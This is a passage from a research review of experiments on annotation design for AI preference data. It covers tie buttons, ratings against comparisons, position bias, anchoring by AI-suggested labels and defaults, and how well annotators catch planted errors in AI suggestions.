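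Contrast between successive items could also affect ratings on a graded preference scale. After a very lopsided pair, two moderately different responses might look almost equal. In 2022, Anthropic's researchers discarded pairs rated almost equal. Random order would spread the loss of these pairs across the dataset but not prevent it. None of the hate speech experiments tested this.

The two or three points of balanced accuracy do not carry over to reward models. A reward model starts from a much larger language model and usually learns from far more judgements, which should reduce random error. Kern and colleagues' classifiers also only sorted tweets, whereas a slight bias in a reward model can become consistent behaviour in the language model trained on its scores.

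Classifiers had no advantage on test labels collected with the same screen design as their training labels, but this is little reassurance for developers of reward models. The designs mostly changed how readily annotators flagged tweets in general, which teaches a classifier little about which tweets to flag. If a layout biases annotators towards short answers, a reward model can learn that bias and would probably score best on test data from the same layout.

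## Experiments on how a preference question is asked

The annotators in the hate speech experiments judged one tweet at a time, whereas most preference data come from comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the driving game mentioned earlier to test whether changes to a comparison task alter people's choices. They taught everyone the scoring first, so unlike with chatbot responses, they knew what people were supposed to value and could check which choices matched the scoring.

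### Two standards for judging a path

Players steered a vehicle around a grid. They earned 50 points for reaching the goal and 1 for a coin, and lost 1 point per move. They lost an extra point for each brick surface or roadblock, and hitting a sheep took away 50 points and ended the game. After learning these rules, they compared pairs of short paths, most of them three moves long, and chose the better one or clicked "can't tell".

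A path's partial return is the total points collected along it. Its regret is the number of points its moves lose compared with the best possible play from the same start. Suppose the goal is five moves away, so the best possible final score is 45. Path A heads away from the goal and picks up a coin on its third move, while path B heads straight for the goal.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points collected so far (partial return) | −2 | −3 |
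| Moves still needed to reach the goal | 8 | 2 |
| Best final score still possible | 40 | 45 |
| Points thrown away (regret) | 5 | 0 |

Path A is better by partial return and path B is better by regret. Most RLHF algorithms assume that people choose by partial return, which they use as the score in the Bradley-Terry formula. If people choose by regret, such an algorithm could assign coins a negative value because people chose path B. Earlier work by some of the same researchers had found that regret describes people's choices better. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues steered how people choose instead of changing the algorithm to fit them.

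### Displayed scores, training and new wording

The researchers randomly assigned people to a control group or to a group steered towards one of the two standards. They then calculated how often each group's choices matched those of someone who applied the standard without error.

In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's partial return on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. The researchers didn't tell anyone to use the numbers. In the second, groups of 10 learned to calculate one of the quantities and practised on 18 pairs of paths, with feedback on 12 of them. The third experiment had nine people per group and changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

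| Change to the task | Choices matching partial return, control → steered | Choices matching regret, control → steered |
|---|---|---|
| Score displayed | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| New wording | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Displaying a score had a large effect, but chatbot developers could not use this method. The scores came from the point system that the algorithm is supposed to learn, and nobody has such a system for chatbot responses. The researchers present this experiment as a proof of concept.

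Training is practical, but the trained groups also saw a new question, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of training. People trained on partial return, for example, were asked which path had the highest "score so far". They followed the rule, but when the researchers asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, their average answer was 4.2 on a seven-point scale. People trained on regret averaged 6.3 for their own rule. Training can therefore produce labels that annotators do not fully endorse, and it improves the labels only if the developer has picked the right rule.

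Rewording the question moved choices towards partial return by about 10 percentage points but did not measurably move them towards regret. Of the three changes, rewording takes the least effort and is the easiest to apply to chatbots, but it is also the least reliable.

### Where the steering failed

Regret training did not carry over to a new game, in which people steered a spaceship to Earth under different scoring. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. People trained on regret found it harder to focus than those trained on partial return, and rated their ability to work out the quantity they were trained on at 4.6 out of 7, compared with 6.0 for the partial return group. But they rated the difficulty of focusing at only 2.4 out of 7, close to "very easy". The researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that the control group already chose by regret 73% of the time and so had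 less room to improve.

Another version of the game added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. This created a third standard, based on where the vehicle actually ended up, including luck. The question about decision-making lowered the match with regret from 65.9% to 61.2%. A question meant to make people count luck, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", raised the match with the third standard by 1.6 points. Neither change was statistically significant. By a second measure of fit, the question about luck shifted choices significantly, but towards regret. The researchers had picked their wordings for the original game by voting among themselves. Trying several on annotators first might have produced better ones.

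Even the successes outside the first experiment are based on very few people. Nine people made the 450 or so choices in each wording group, but the significance tests treat every choice as independent. One person with an unusual way of choosing could move a group's result by several points.

The researchers also excluded participants who misunderstood the game or preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. They removed 33 of 60 people from the wording experiment and 19 of 49 from the training experiment. The training experiment's control group lost 9 of 19 people, but its regret group lost only 1 of 11, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

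### What the algorithm learned from the choices

The researchers then used an algorithm to infer the scoring from people's choices alone, and tested how well a simulated vehicle performed when it was guided by the inferred scoring. They called the result near-optimal if the vehicle closed more than 90% of the gap between random and perfect play. To see how often this happened, they split each group's choices into equal batches and inferred a separate scoring from each.

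Showing people scores generally improved the learned scoring, and so did training them to judge by regret. In the original game, rewording the question helped with both standards, even though the regret wording had not brought people's choices closer to the regret standard. This makes it harder to attribute the improvement to people following the standards more closely. The researchers judged these results from graphs, without significance tests, so some may be due to chance.

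Partial-return training made the learned scoring worse, despite its large effect on people's choices. This is probably because people compared paths with the same number of moves. If two paths both have three moves, adding the same amount to the score for every move leaves the difference between their totals unchanged, so the algorithm cannot tell whether a move loses or earns a point. A vehicle that loses a point with each move will go to the goal quickly, but it may never get there if the learned scoring gives it points for moving.

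A well-designed question cannot make up for comparisons that lack the necessary information. Pairs in which one path reaches the goal early can provide that information, but the researchers had selected paths at random and had too few of these pairs. When they added 50 such pairs with computer-generated labels, the learned scoring improved for every group.

The choice between these standards matters little for ordinary chatbot training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that in most RLHF for language models, annotators judge a single response, and the standards then give the same answer. The choice should matter more for agents that work through long tasks. An annotator comparing two half-finished programs could prefer the one that passes more tests so far or the one with the sounder design, and "Which is better?" does not specify which quality to reward.

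### Ratings against comparisons

Changing the form of the answer can also change the result. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) asked annotators to rate single responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot model, on a scale of 1 to 7. Annotators also compared pairs of responses and could call the two equal. The researchers then converted the ratings into comparisons by checking which response had the higher score.

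The paper's text says the two formats disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Its table gives 59.4% for people and 58% for GPT-3.5-Turbo, which did the same task, so the two figures seem to have been swapped. More importantly, most of the disagreement involves a tie in one format and a preference in the other.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, ran a more tightly controlled version. They had 33 computer science students label 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. Each student rated responses one at a time from 1 to 5 and, at a different time, compared the same responses in pairs, in a new order. This let the researchers check how often each student's ratings agreed with that student's choices in the paired comparisons.

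| Ratings and comparisons of the same pair | Bansal and colleagues | Dsouza and Kovatchev |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 60% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 28% |
| Opposite verdicts | 14.2% | 12% |

The two studies found very different rates of ties but similar rates of opposite verdicts. Rating scales produce ties easily, because two responses can both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better. About 80% of the human ratings in Bansal and colleagues' study were above 4, so most responses received one of only three scores. Ties explain only part of the disagreement between formats, because the formats picked different responses in about a third of the pairs where both produced a preference.

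Some of these reversals would happen even if the format stayed the same. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority view of three others, all using comparisons, and gave half a point when only one side called a tie. Agreement was 62.7%. Scoring the study's ratings against its comparisons in the same way gives 63.1%, so changing the format seems to have caused about as much disagreement as changing the annotator. Both figures are low, since random answers with the same share of ties would score roughly 55%.

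Dsouza and Kovatchev's results support the same conclusion. Students agreed with themselves across the two formats more than they agreed with one another within either format. Kappa, which is read in the same way as Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.50 between a student's own answers in the two formats, 0.38 between different students rating responses, and 0.40 between different students comparing them.

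Dsouza and Kovatchev argue that ratings and comparisons may measure different things. They also found that annotators mostly disagreed on different pairs in the two formats. This is weak evidence, because with only two annotators per pair, chance strongly affects which pairs show disagreement. Nobody repeated the task in the same format, so the researchers cannot tell how many of the opposite verdicts (12%) were ordinary inconsistency. Slovic's idea that people construct different preferences under different procedures is therefore plausible here but untested.

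### Whether comparisons produce better agreement

Dsouza and Kovatchev found almost no difference in how much people agree when they compare responses and when they rate them, although developers often assume that comparisons produce more agreement. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024), in *PARIKSHA*, found slightly more agreement on comparisons (kappa of 0.54) than on ratings (0.49) in about 90,000 human judgements of chatbot responses in 10 Indian languages. Most of the annotators who gave feedback found comparing easier. But annotators rated grammar, quality and invented facts separately, so the content of the question changed along with its format.

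*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer advantage for comparisons over ratings when the items were pictures. Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on composition, colour and three other qualities. They first rated each painting from 1 to 5, then compared pairs from the same category. After the researchers converted the ratings into comparisons of the same pairs, agreement (kappa) was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted ratings.

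Ratings were worse because experts used the scale differently, even though they could all consult reference paintings for the score levels. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes ranged from 10% to 81% across experts. Comparisons avoid this problem because they don't require experts to decide what each score means.

The advantage of comparisons may partly reflect familiarity and effort. The experts always rated the paintings first and compared them after a two-day break, so they already knew the paintings when they made the comparisons. They also spent about 108 hours on comparisons and 7 on ratings. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage with equal numbers of judgements, but that check does not remove any effect of having seen the paintings before.

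For a developer with a fixed budget, the extra time comparisons take could matter more than the gain in agreement. One expert's comparisons produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.86 with the ranking from all five experts' comparisons. Three experts' ratings took about a fifth of the time and produced a ranking that had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking from all five experts' ratings. These figures measure how stable each format is, not which ranking is right, but they suggest that hiring more people to give ratings can be a reasonable alternative to collecting comparisons.

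It is unclear how far the result applies to text. An expert can look back and forth between two paintings in seconds, but someone comparing two long answers has to remember one while reading the other.

Asking for a longer ranking may also reduce agreement. In Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, six annotators first picked the best of five summaries, then used a new screen to rank as many of the top summaries as they liked. Agreement on the best summary fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, though it recovered to 0.52 over the last 100 items. The longer ranking may not have caused the drop, because the new screen also added a tool for highlighting words and the annotators had used the old screen for six months. All six called the highlighting tool useful, including one who never used it, so annotators' opinions of a feature are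 not a reliable measure of how they use it.

### How the format can change which model wins

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether the evaluation format affects which model looks best. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons. They then used each reward model to select the best of 64 responses from Alpaca, and people judged the selected responses against those from an OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

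When people compared the responses side by side, Alpaca won 33.9% of the time without a reward model, 39.2% with the reward model trained on ratings, and 45.1% with the one trained on comparisons. When people rated each response separately, the gain over Alpaca alone was 5 points with the reward model trained on ratings and 4.3 points with the one trained on comparisons.

The researchers conclude that each evaluation format favours the model trained with the same format, but the evidence from human evaluators is weaker. Changing the format erased a 5.9-point lead, but the other model's resulting 0.7-point lead is well within chance for 553 test requests. The two reward models also learned by different methods from different amounts of data, and both used AI labels. The experiment therefore shows that the human answer format can affect an evaluation, but not what happens when developers train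 on human ratings instead of human comparisons.

### The tie button

These studies show that many people use a tie button if they have one, but none compared otherwise identical screens with and without the button. Annotators called 31% of comparisons equal in Bansal and colleagues' study and 20% in Dsouza and Kovatchev's. Among Zhao and colleagues' painting experts, the share ranged from zero to 26%. Experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group, and the researchers suggest that too many ties hide real differences.

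Some ties may come from an unclear question. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' training experiment, the control group answered "can't tell" for 27 of 500 pairs. People trained on partial return gave that answer for 3 pairs, and people trained on regret for 9. Each group saw the same paths, so a definite rule seems to have removed most of the indecision.

A tie can also mean that both responses are bad. Watts and colleagues gave annotators a single button for responses that were equally good or equally bad. When both responses contained invented information, annotators still chose a winner 53% of the time. That can be reasonable if one invention is less harmful than the other, but a developer who sees only the choice would not know that both responses were wrong.

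Zhao and colleagues used an extension of the Bradley-Terry model that Roger Davidson published in 1970, which allows for ties:

P(tie) = ν / (exp(d/2) + exp(−d/2) + ν)

Here d is the difference between the two scores, and ν reflects how readily people declare ties. If ν is 1, people call a tie 33% of the time when the responses are equally good, 24% when d is 2 and 12% when d is 4. The remaining choices follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who discards ties, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, therefore loses data but should still estimate d correctly if people behave as this model assumes.

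Removing the "tie" button could distort the estimated gap between two responses. Suppose the true gap is 2 and everyone who would have called a tie picks a response at random instead. The better response then wins 79% of the time, and the ordinary formula gives a gap of only 1.3. If those people pick the longer response instead, they add a bias towards length. A forced choice works better if they have a slight but real preference, because the developer then learns something that a tie would not have shown. Which of these happens probably depends on the annotators and the task, and a developer could easily test it by giving half the annotators the button.

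### Left and right

An experiment that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977 suggests that position alone can determine a choice. Shoppers had to pick the best of several identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the one on the far left, and did not mention position when they explained their choices. This rightward bias conflicts with the early-option advantage that satisficing theory predicts.

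Watts and colleagues found little sign of such a position effect with chatbot responses. They repeated 10% of their comparisons with the two responses swapped, and on average more than 90% of human verdicts stayed the same, so position and ordinary inconsistency together changed fewer than one in ten. If these verdicts combined three annotators' votes, as others in the study did, individual annotators were probably less consistent. But if most annotators had favored the same position, the majority vote would still have shown it.

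Counting how often annotators choose each position is not enough to diagnose position bias. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, students preferred the first response 43% of the time and the second 37% of the time. But when students rated the responses one at a time, they gave top marks to 23% of the first responses and 16% of the second, so the first responses seem to have won more often because they were better.

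These findings are consistent with the stockings experiment, because position should matter most when people have little other basis for choosing. The shoppers were choosing among stockings with no real differences. Watts and colleagues compared 30 models, ranging from GPT-4o to small models with a poor command of some of the languages, so many of the choices must have been easy. Their annotators could also declare a tie.

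Under the Bradley-Terry formula with a position term, introduced earlier, a habit of favoring one position that is strong enough to turn an even split into 60–40 would turn a 95–5 split only into about 97–3. AI judges show the same pattern, although they can be far more sensitive to order than Watts and colleagues' annotators were. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) found that swapping two responses changed GPT-4's verdict more often when their scores were close.

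The average of more than 90% is therefore a poor guide to the hardest comparisons. Developers often collect preferences between two responses from the same model, which are likely to be closer in quality than responses from a strong model and a weak one. Position could have a larger effect on those pairs, especially if the responses are long and the screen has no tie button. Developers could test this by repeating some of those comparisons with the sides swapped and reporting the results for close pairs separately.

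## Experiments with suggested labels and pre-selected answers

A suggested label is a stronger cue than a response's position on the screen, which implies nothing about whether the response is better. In many projects, a model labels each item first and annotators check the result. Researchers have often tested this setup on questions without one right answer, such as which theme a remark belongs to. Beck and colleagues knew the right answers in their experiment on AI suggestions, so they could also count the mistakes that annotators failed to correct.

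### Suggestions in three formats

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) used 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccination. Five annotators labelled each excerpt by ticking which of 20 themes it touched on, such as the influence of employers on health decisions. The researchers counted a theme as present if at least three annotators ticked it.

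One group saw no suggestions. The others saw labels from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a list under the excerpt headed "Suggested tags", the same list headed "Suggested tags from AI", or a coloured highlight on the suggested answer options. The researchers repeated the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1, an open model, and again with conversations from Boston. Altogether, 410 annotators (350 according to the published abstract) produced more than 7,000 annotations.

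The main measure was overlap, the share of the model's labels that the annotators also gave.

| What annotators saw | At least 3 of 5 gave the model's label | At least 4 of 5 | All 5 | Seconds per excerpt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions (overlap with GPT-4) | 40% | 24% | 8% | 54 |
| GPT-4's suggestions, across the three formats | 81–87% | 56–65% | 28–38% | 66–79 |
| Llama's suggestions as a list (overlap with Llama) | 65% | 53% | 30% | 91 |

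All three formats more than doubled the overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's labels. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference, although this is milder than warning them about the AI's mistakes.

Highlighting produced the most unanimity, with 38% of GPT-4's labels chosen by all five annotators. The significance test that Schroeder and colleagues report compares this with the 8% among people without suggestions, so the evidence that suggestions increase unanimity is stronger than the evidence that highlighting increases it more than a list does. The paper also calls the highlighted labels "pre-filled", so it is unclear whether an annotator who did nothing would have submitted them.

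Suggestions did not make annotators faster, but the groups with suggestions also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were, so the times are not strictly comparable. Annotators took about 12 seconds longer with a list than with highlighting. The extra question cannot explain this difference, because both groups answered it. The list probably took longer because annotators had to read it and then find the matching boxes.

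### An answer key that favours the model

Developers often measure a model by comparing its labels with an answer key of people's labels. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's labels that are in the answer key, and recall is the share of the answer key's labels that the model found.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

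Suppose a model assigns a theme to 20 excerpts, the answer key assigns it to 10, and 8 excerpts are in both sets. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.53.

GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 when the answer key was the majority label from unaided people, and 0.79 when the key came from people who had seen its suggestions as a list. GPT-4's own labels were the same both times, so the whole gain came from changing the answer key. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the key came from people who had seen Llama's suggestions.

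The score rose most, from 0.20 to 0.76, for a theme about health education, on which people and GPT-4 had rarely agreed. It stayed at 0.81 for remarks about life after the pandemic, on which they had already agreed well.

The suggestions also changed the conclusions an analyst would draw about the community. By majority vote, unaided annotators found 4 excerpts in which speakers based their vaccine decisions on data, while annotators who saw GPT-4's list found 19. This motive would have ranked as the rarest of three personal motives with the unaided labels, but tied for second with the assisted ones.

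Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that testing a model on labels it influenced is not standard practice. But they expect it to become more common as more projects have people approve a model's output and then treat the result as human judgement. If a developer built a safety benchmark this way, the model that drafted the labels would have an unfair advantage over the other models tested.

The problem predates chatbots and also affects tasks that aren't matters of opinion. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied people who corrected the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of sentences. Scoring the parser against the corrected output overstated its performance. The corrected annotations were also lower in quality than those people made without the parser.

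### Experts, and the same people twice

Schroeder and colleagues point out that crowd workers may be unusually easy to influence. In *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) tested four international policy experts, who assigned 20 topics to paragraphs from interviews about AI policy in India. Each expert labelled one interview unaided and another with GPT-4's labels on the screen. Each interview went to one expert with suggestions and one without.

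The experts' agreement with GPT-4 (kappa) averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. GPT-4's average precision and recall give an F1 of about 0.50 when measured against the unaided labels and 0.75 against the assisted ones, so GPT-4 appeared to improve nearly as much as it did with crowd workers.

Agreement with GPT-4 was 9 to 48 percentage points higher with suggestions for each of the four interviews. Choi and colleagues report an extremely small p-value, but their test treats about 176 paragraphs as independent when only four people took part. If suggestions had no effect, agreement would still be higher with them for all four interviews one time in 16. The two largest differences, both above 40 points, are harder to attribute to chance.

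Unlike the crowd workers, the experts worked faster with suggestions, averaging 225 words per minute instead of 96. These averages exclude one expert whose work was interrupted. That expert was slower with suggestions (208 words per minute) than without them (251), and including them reduces the average gain in speed from 133% to about 64%.

An earlier stage of the study suggests that experts may also overlook what a model leaves out. Two experts listed 27 topics from scratch. The other two started from GPT-4's list of 22 and ended up with 12, mostly by merging or deleting topics. The experts read different interviews, so the numbers are only suggestive. But five of the 20 topics on the final list, which all four experts agreed on, had no counterpart on GPT-4's list. One was policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping although it took up little of the text.

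*ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) compared two rounds of labelling by the same people. The annotators labelled social media comments about the housing market for how concerned each commenter was and what the commenter thought was making housing more or less affordable. They worked unaided in the first round and corrected a language model's labels in the second. Agreement was much higher in the second round. The mix of labels also changed, as did which labels appeared together.

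The model's own labels did not change in a similar way between rounds, which suggests that a difference in the comments was not the cause. Practice is harder to rule out, because the annotators had already done one round before they saw suggestions. If half of them had started with suggestions, the researchers could have separated the effect of practice from the effect of the suggestions.

*Divide, Cache, Conquer* (2025) found much less influence in a small check. Two annotators judged which emotions a text might evoke. When they corrected a model's labels for 40 texts, they agreed with each other and with the model 70% to 80% of the time. Without the model's labels, agreement was only slightly lower and the work took about 50% longer, so the researchers kept the suggestions. This is weak evidence because there were only two annotators. Raw agreement is also an imprecise measure, since two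 people who leave most boxes empty agree on most of them.

### Suggestions that people edit

Annotators sometimes rework suggestions heavily. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 volunteers marked when events began and ended in surveillance-style videos, described each event, and labelled it normal or abnormal. Each volunteer labelled five videos from scratch and five in which a model had already proposed segments and labels.

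The suggestions cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds and raised agreement between annotators from 0.62 to 0.67, on a scale read like kappa. When the researchers looked for the source of the extra agreement, they found that annotators with suggestions agreed more closely on timing. The spread in their end times for an event fell by about 40%.

The variety of the annotators' labels, measured by entropy, hardly changed. Entropy is higher when annotators divide more evenly among more labels. It fell from 1.18 to 1.17 for the type of event and from 0.64 to 0.60 for the normal-or-abnormal label. Annotators relabelled half of the suggested segments and left 24% unchanged.

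This result is more encouraging, because disagreement about exactly when an event ends is mostly noise, while disagreement about whether it is abnormal can reflect a real difference of opinion. But entropy does not show which label is more popular. A 70–30 split in favour of "normal" has the same entropy as a 70–30 split in favour of "abnormal", so suggestions could have reversed the majority view without changing the entropy.

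The annotators also never deleted a suggested segment, which may mean that they worked within the model's division of the video instead of making their own. Gutiérrez and colleagues accept that their pilot study cannot rule out this subtler form of anchoring.

The task may partly explain why these annotators changed the suggestions so much. Agreeing with a suggested theme only requires ticking a box, but annotators who agree with a suggested video segment may still need to adjust its start and end. Once they are editing a segment, changing its label takes little extra effort.

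### Pre-selected answers

Pre-selected answers could influence annotators more than suggested labels do. Several survey experiments have measured the effect of such defaults, but none concerns data for aligning AI models.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2019), in *Incentives in Surveys*, asked 864 people in the United States about their emotions, health choices and vocabulary. For about half of them, the answer box already contained an answer, which they could keep with one click or replace by dragging it out and dragging another in. For the questions about emotions, the researchers pre-selected the answer that people usually give less often.

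Pre-selecting an answer raised the share of people who gave it by about 8 percentage points overall. The effect was 13 points for emotions and 9 points when people chose between a longer life and better health. Pre-selection had no effect when they chose between poor health and a treatment that might kill them.

People who rejected a default took 15% longer than people who gave the same answer without one, and people who kept it took 14% less time. Offering some participants extra pay under a scoring rule designed to reward honest answers cut the default's effect by more than half for the emotion questions but made no significant difference for the others. Saving effort therefore seems to be only part of the reason defaults work.

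The starting position of a slider also acts as a default. *Where Should I Start?* describes four web experiments with about 5,800 people in total. On scales with 101 points, more people chose 25, 50, 75 or 100 when the slider started there, as expected of a default. On scales with 7 or 21 points, the starting position had no consistent effect. In *Slider bars in multi-device web surveys*, Maineri, Bison and Luijkx (2021) also found that the starting position affected answers in two surveys of students at the University of Trento. These results suggest that the starting position is more likely to affect ratings of chatbot responses on a slider from 0 to 100 than on a seven-point scale like InstructGPT's.

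Image labelling is closer to AI training. *Label Smarter, Not Harder* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2023) compared how often people chose a label for an ambiguous image when they knew it was the proposed label and when they did not. People who knew chose it more often, by 5 to 6 percentage points in three datasets and by 12 in a fourth. The researchers call this a default effect. The averages probably understate the influence of a bad proposal, because most people would have chosen the proposed labels anyway.

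Schmarje and colleagues found that people accept a proposal more often when it is more plausible, roughly in a straight line. Leaving out a small adjustment, their formula is:

P(accept) = δ + (1 − δ) × p

Here p is the share of people who would choose the label unaided. One can read δ as the share of the remaining people who accept the proposed label. δ ranged from 10% to 58% across the four datasets and was 36% for the dataset with the 12-point effect.

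Suppose δ is 36% and the model proposes a wrong label that only 10% of annotators would choose unaided. With the proposal, 42% choose it. If five annotators vote independently, the chance that a majority picks the wrong label rises from 1% to 36%.

The researchers also used the formula in reverse to estimate what people would have chosen unaided. Combined with a second adjustment, this removed between 20% and 65% of the bias.

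If the formula applied to preference data, highlighting one of two equally good responses would turn an even split into 55–45 at a δ of 10% and 68–32 at a δ of 36%. In the Bradley-Terry model, these splits correspond to score differences of 0.2 and 0.75. No experiment appears to have measured the real effect for chatbot responses. The effect would matter most if a reward model's scores determined which response was highlighted, because annotators would then tend to confirm the model's existing rankings.

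### Whether suggestions improve the labels

A shared suggestion can raise agreement while making labels worse, so the higher agreement in these studies does not show that the labels are better. Kappa's correction for chance does not remove this effect. If every annotator accepted every suggestion, kappa would be 1 even if the suggestions were wrong.

But the unaided labels may also be wrong. The crowd workers in Schroeder and colleagues' study had 20 themes to consider for each excerpt, and they agreed with one another only weakly or moderately. Suppose a theme is present and a suggestion raises each annotator's chance of noticing it from 40% to 70%. By the same arithmetic as in the earlier voting example, the chance that a majority of five finds it rises from 32% to 84%. That is close to the rise from 40% to more than 80% in the experiment, and it can happen without anyone accepting a wrong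 label.

Other results from the experiment fit either explanation. Llama's labels had an F1 score of 0.62 against GPT-4's, higher than either model's score against unaided people. The people may have been careless, or the two models may have misunderstood the themes in the same way. Annotators with suggestions said they understood the task better, but they did not do significantly better on questions that checked their understanding. Those questions left little room for improvement because the researchers had chosen ones on which nearly everyone already agreed.

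The best evidence that suggestions help comes from *Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021). This team, which is not the one that ran the hate speech experiments, had 21 students label German tweets as supporting, opposing or merely mentioning government measures against COVID-19, or as unrelated to them. To check accuracy, they mixed in 60 tweets that experts had already labelled.

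| Group of seven students | Accuracy on the experts' tweets | Agreement (kappa) | Suggestions that matched the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 71% | 0.48 | – |
| Suggestions from a fixed model | 91% | 0.78 | 97% |
| Suggestions from a model retrained on each student's labels | 83% | 0.65 | 94% |

The gain in accuracy is large, but the test overstated how accurate the suggestions were. A student who accepted every suggestion from the fixed model without reading the tweets would have scored 97%, probably because the researchers had trained the model on expert-labelled tweets that included these 60. On tweets kept out of training, the model was right 68% of the time.

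The students kept about 73% of the fixed model's suggestions, and this share didn't rise as they went on. The researchers excluded one student who had accepted nearly all the suggestions in under a second each.

Beck, Lee and colleagues also trained new models on each group's labels, leaving out the 60 test tweets. Models trained on labels from the groups with suggestions predicted the experts' labels better. They take this as evidence that the suggestions passed on the experts' knowledge. But the suggestions came from a model trained on those same expert labels, so the students could have copied its answers without learning anything.

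An experiment could test whether suggestions teach annotators the task. Half of the annotators would get suggestions for a first set of items, and everyone would then label a second set without them. Experts who had seen no suggestions would have to write the answer key. The annotators who had suggestions should be more accurate on the second set if they learned from them, but not if the suggestions only anchored them.

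Removing the suggestions would not show whether they anchored annotators or helped them notice things, because either effect would stop once the suggestions were gone. Researchers could instead add some randomly chosen wrong labels to the model's suggestions. Annotators who use suggestions as reminders should reject most of the wrong labels, while anchored annotators would accept many of them.

Schroeder and colleagues have released their labels, so anyone could run a partial check without a new experiment by scoring GPT-4 on the labels of people who saw Llama's suggestions. If suggestions mainly help people notice themes, GPT-4's score should rise on these labels too. The most informative excerpts would be those on which the two models disagree, because each group of annotators saw a different suggestion.

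When a study aims to measure how opinion is divided, experts cannot supply the correct answers. The standard has to be the results from a large sample of the same population labelling without suggestions. Suggestions would be an improvement only if they brought a small group's results closer to those of the large sample.

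## Experiments on catching a model's mistakes

A person's verdict on a model's answer is most useful when the answer is wrong. A reviewer who approves everything leaves the same record as a careful reviewer whose model made no mistakes, so approvals alone do not show whether anyone was checking. To test this, researchers need to know which answers are wrong, so some plant errors and others use questions that already have reliable answers.

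### Checking emissions figures

For *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment on AI suggestions, Beck and colleagues recruited 2,784 people in the United States and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Participants saw a figure for one year and one category of emissions, attributed to an AI, and were asked whether it was correct. Krosnick and Presser advise against yes-or-no questions of this kind. Beck and colleagues wrote the suggestions by hand so they could control where to plant errors.

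They varied three features of the task independently, which made eight groups:

- Half of the annotators had to type the correct value whenever they rejected a suggestion. The others only had to reject it.
- The first three suggestions were either all right or all wrong.
- Half of the annotators could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

The researchers used these measures:

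Accuracy = (right suggestions accepted + wrong suggestions rejected) / all suggestions

Undercorrection = wrong suggestions accepted / all wrong suggestions

Overcorrection = right suggestions rejected / all right suggestions

They scored only the last seven tables, where four suggestions were wrong and three were right. An annotator would have scored 57% by rejecting every suggestion and 43% by accepting every one.

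Annotators who had to type corrections rejected fewer suggestions than those who did not have to type anything, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer right answers. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the other group. In a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent, accuracy did not differ between the groups.

The paper's abstract is more alarming than these figures. According to the abstract, requiring corrections "reduced human engagement" and made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. It omits that they also rejected fewer right ones. The requirement would still be harmful where missing an error is much worse than making a needless correction.

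Requiring annotators to type the right value may have reduced rejections in two ways. The more obvious is that some annotators accepted the AI's value to save effort, which would explain the extra missed errors. Annotators also had to look for the right value before typing it, and some may have found that the AI was right, which would explain why accuracy did not fall. The experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

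Neither early errors nor the bonus had a clear effect. People who saw three wrong suggestions at the start were no better at catching later errors than people who saw three right ones. This counts against the idea that annotators quickly decide how far to trust a model, although ten tables may be too few for trust to build up. The bonus was small and went to only one person in ten, so a larger one might have worked.

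Attitudes to AI mattered more. About 1,230 of the annotators had answered a survey about their attitudes at least a week earlier. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate than those who viewed AI more favourably, but they also rejected more correct suggestions. The researchers measured these attitudes rather than changing them, so something else about the sceptics could explain the difference. Sceptics also had an advantage because most of the scored suggestions were wrong. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the correct suggestions they reject could outweigh the extra errors they catch.

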